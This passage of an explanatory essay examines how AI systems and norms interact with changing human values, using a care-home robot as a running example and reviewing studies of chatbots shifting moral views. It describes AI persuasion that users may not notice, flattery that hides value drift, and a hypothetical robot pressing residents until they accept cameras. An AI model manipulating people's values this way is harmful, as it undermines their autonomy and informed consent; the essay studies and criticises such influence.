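Keswani and colleagues also found more systematic changes. For example, many participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons too.

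### Value-norm equilibrium

Once the home knows that a change is real, it has to decide what to revise. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model for this. In the model, values are intrinsic motivators, which people act on for their own sake, and norms are extrinsic motivators, which come from other people's expectations. A sociotechnical system is in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that people can follow both. Each member is a person together with any AI agent that acts for them, and the person remains accountable for what the agent does.

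Two processes restore the equilibrium when it fails. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules. In value reflection, members reconsider their priorities or notice one they hadn't been aware of. Ajmeri and colleagues think a system needs both. An organisation whose members never reflect on their values has to keep adding complicated rules, and one that only adjusts its rules to its members may end up following passing demands.

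They list six kinds of mismatch, with examples mostly from a pandemic.

| What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's actions and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's actions and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and other people's | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
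| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination requirement outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and what people do | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

The care home's mask rule illustrates this process. During the pandemic, the managers required every visitor to wear a mask throughout the building and programmed the robot to remind anyone who took theirs off. A year later, the robot's records show that visitors remove their masks on 70% of visits. The managers can see from this that the norm and visitors' behaviour don't match, but not which of the two should change.

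They ask the visitors why. On 40 of those visits, the resident was hard of hearing and needed to see the visitor's lips. On the other 30, the visitor thought the danger had passed. The managers also talk to the residents and learn that a man with lung disease has stopped coming to the lounge because so many people there are unmasked. The robot had no record of this because he hadn't broken any rule.

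The managers then revise the norm. Visitors must wear masks in the lounge and corridors, but each resident decides what happens in their own room. Explaining the change prompts value reflection. A son who had thought of himself as considerate hears about the man with lung disease and realises that he had been putting his own comfort first. A month later, visitors break the rule on only ten visits in 100, and the man with lung disease is back in the lounge. If the visitors who still break the rule turn out to have a good reason, the process starts again.

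The managers could have improved their figures much more easily by scrapping the rule, because there would have been no violations to count, but the man with lung disease would still be in his room. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise that compliance is a poor measure of equilibrium, partly because people may comply only out of fear of punishment, that a system can work well when it is only close to equilibrium, and that some disobedience is desirable. In the care home, the visitors who broke the rule for deaf relatives gave the managers their best evidence that it needed changing.

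"Value Alignment as a Sociotechnical Process" predicts that the mismatch between values and norms will have tipping points. An organisation reaches one when changed values force it to revise a norm, for example because people have lost confidence that it can keep them safe. It reaches another when people have lived with a norm for so long that their values change. People stop trusting rules that are revised too slowly, but they can't coordinate if the rules change too quickly. Nobody has yet worked out where these tipping points lie. The paper is a research agenda with no experimental results, so it doesn't show that an organisation using the model would do better than one that simply listened to complaints.

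Ajmeri and colleagues say that guiding a system towards equilibrium includes "influencing the values of its member actors", which is an uncomfortable part of the agenda. An organisation that treats mismatch as a score to reduce can change its rules or change its people, and it may find changing its people easier. The son reconsidered because he learned a fact about another resident, but the score would have improved just as much if the robot had nagged him until he stopped objecting.

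### Audits, standards and red lines

Somebody has to notice these mismatches and have the power to act on them. To support this, the World Economic Forum's contributors recommend that organisations keep involving stakeholders after a system is in use, and document which values they considered, how they tested for them and which uses they consider appropriate. For the mask rule, the record would include the managers' reasons.

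*Value Alignment as a Sociotechnical Process* recommends both internal and independent audits. Internal teams know the setting and can find problems early, while independent auditors are more objective. The care home probably needs both. Its own staff would know that a resident had stopped coming to the lounge, but they might hesitate to report that he stopped because of the managers' rule.

The contributors also recommend ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations set up, run and improve their management of AI. Following it should make an organisation more likely to notice a problem and assign someone to fix it. But it can't be used to decide whether one resident's hearing matters more than her neighbour's lungs, so a home could follow it carefully and still have a bad rule.

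Red lines are limits that a system must never cross, such as a ban on making potentially harmful decisions without human oversight. The contributors call them non-negotiable but also say that organisations should update them regularly. These two demands are compatible if different people control the limits and the everyday settings. User complaints or a manager's hurry shouldn't change the robot's red lines, but a public process with independent members could. It would also make sense to require stronger agreement for loosening a limit than for tightening one.

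The white paper presents these measures as good practice and reports no evidence that they change how systems behave. For example, an auditor may find a fault that nobody fixes, or residents may attend meetings that have no effect on the software. A useful study would check, six months after a large number of audits, which recommendations had changed what the systems did. Comparing these systems with similar unaudited ones would show how much would have changed anyway.

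### How AI systems change people's values

Values can change for reasons outside the system, but a technology can also change the values of its users. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways this happens.

| What the technology changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators made it possible to preserve organs after brain death, which raised new questions about donation and about what death is |
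| The costs of a choice | Cheap contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and the taboo against it weakened |
| Whom people can have relationships with | Robots may become companions, and people have to decide whether they owe them anything |
| What people expect of each other | Email on phones led employers to expect quick replies, and some countries then restricted messages outside working hours |
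| The balance of power | Car buyers could compare prices online, and sales staff became more honest |
| How people see a situation | Ultrasound images led parents to see a foetus as a possible patient |

One change in social norms can lead to another. Danaher and Sætra cite research by Adshade suggesting that contraception also reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage. As more unmarried people had sex, some had children, and this came to seem normal.

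A care robot could work in several of these ways at once. If it messages a resident's daughter every evening to say that her mother is well, the daughter no longer has to phone to find out. After a few years, families may think that relying on the messages is all anyone could expect of a daughter. No designer chose that norm, and a test of the robot's behaviour wouldn't detect it. McKinlay and colleagues also mention the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern about "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to machines get worse at making them.

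Danaher and Sætra's list classifies changes but does not measure their size. Recent experiments provide some measurements, at least for conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever produced the best overall consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

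People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Before the conversations, the two groups were almost identical. The table shows the gap between them afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Moral inclination | Straight after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Following moral rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Producing the best consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which understates the change, since the gap over moral rules shrank by about two-fifths. Much of the effect lasted, though some participants may simply have remembered their verdicts on the 20 dilemmas. The first study had no group without a chatbot, but the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the gap is good evidence that the choice of principles made a difference.

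The second study, of 274 Americans, makes it less likely that memory explains everything. It included a group that had no chatbot, and afterwards everyone considered 11 policies that the chatbot conversations had not covered, such as mandatory vaccination and legalising assisted dying. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot cared more about moral rules, and the analysis linked this to less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The other chatbot had no such effect on any of them. The link depends on a statistical model of how moral inclinations affect policy views, so it is weaker evidence than the change in the inclinations themselves. This study also had no follow-up.

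*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion in a smaller experiment. The researchers had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and instructed a chatbot to argue for a lower rating if a person's rating was above 5 and a higher one if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For acts that people had judged leniently, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to those figures. Conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change people's ratings.

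According to the abstract, the effects grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two ratings were not statistically significant. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle by chance, which is the direction the chatbot always pushed. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, they conclude that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone and still know that person is trying to change their mind.

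These chatbots argued about one moral case after another, which an ordinary assistant rarely does. But Lyu and colleagues' results should concern anyone who writes principles for a widely used model, as OpenAI did when it revised its Model Spec. Those principles may affect users' moral views as well as the model's behaviour.

### An assistant that remembers too well

An assistant with no principles of its own could also influence people by holding them to the values they used to have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model and no data from real users, so its results show only what follows from the model's assumptions.

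In the model, a user's values are a point in space. Another point represents the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and a third is the assistant's record of her values. She moves towards the best values at a rate *w* as she learns from experience, and towards the assistant's record at a rate *α*, because she keeps hearing advice based on it. The assistant updates its record towards her actual values at a rate *λ*. If the best values move at a steady speed *v*, she follows them at a distance of

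(*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*)

With the paper's default settings (*w* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.1), she is 40 time steps behind. Without the assistant's influence she would be 20 steps behind, and if *α* were 0.5 she would be 120 steps behind. An assistant that learns faster adds much less delay. Raising *λ* to 0.5 while keeping *α* at 0.1 leaves her 24 steps behind.

She has no easy way to notice the problem. The distance between her values and the assistant's record is *v* ÷ *λ*, which doesn't depend on *α*. At the default settings, the assistant is always ten steps behind her, whether she is 20 steps behind the world or 120. If she judges the assistant by how well it understands her, she will keep trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it worse by hiding even the ten-step gap.

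The effect can spread to institutions. If institutions adjust to people's values as quickly as people adjust to their circumstances, society in the model changes at half the speed it otherwise would, and at the default settings the assistants reduce this to a third.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in conditions and described users under strong influence as trapped. "Delayed" would be more accurate, because the simulation ended 120 steps after the change. With the default learning rates, their equations imply that a user closes half the gap in about 25 steps when *α* is 0.1 and about 80 when it is 0.5. She eventually catches up if conditions stay the same, because the assistant keeps learning from her.

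A more serious limitation is that the model treats adapting one's values to current conditions as an improvement. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that reminded people of their earlier values might do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence when a user's values are far from those that suit current conditions. But somebody would have to tell the assistant which values those are, which raises the normative question again.

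### Adapting to a change the system caused

The care home has offered to put the robot's cameras in residents' bedrooms. In the first year, 70% of residents refused. Two years later only 40% refuse, and the managers are thinking of turning the cameras on by default. If the robot itself made residents care less about privacy, the managers would be treating its influence as the residents' consent. New residents would then arrive in a home where cameras were normal, and the next survey would probably show even less concern.

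One reply is that a system should serve whatever people want now, since anything else is paternalistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system optimised for current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences. Holding the robot to the residents' original values would remove the incentive to manipulate, but it would also stop the robot from respecting a resident who had thought about the cameras and changed her mind.

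The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes giving some weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. This is a reasonable guide for someone making her own decision, but it is riskier in a machine that can influence her future values, because the machine could steer her towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

Another approach is to look at how the change came about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation, and draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. A resident may be happy to let experience change her mind about cameras but object to the robot wearing her down. But a system could influence those preferences too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable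 Reward Functions*, examine how hard it is to choose any standard of optimal behaviour when the changes may be legitimate, and note that philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate.

The managers can start by finding out how much of the change the robot caused, without settling that debate. If refusals fell only from 70% to 60% in similar homes without the robot, the robot may account for 20 of the 30 percentage points. Its influence alone doesn't make the change illegitimate. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Few people would want to reverse that effect just because a machine produced it.

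So the managers also need to know what the robot did. Residents may have seen that staff reached a neighbour within minutes of her fall and that the home deleted the footage the same day, which would be relevant to their decision. Or the robot may have asked them every evening and called their refusal "unsafe" until they gave in. An outsider with no stake in the cameras could tell the residents how their views had changed, give them the best case for refusing, and ask again. This would be a fairer test than another survey by the robot, though it wouldn't prove that their answers were free of the robot's influence.

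Meanwhile, the home can leave the cameras off by default and turn one on for any resident who asks. Residents who have changed their minds get what they want, and new ones can still decide for themselves.
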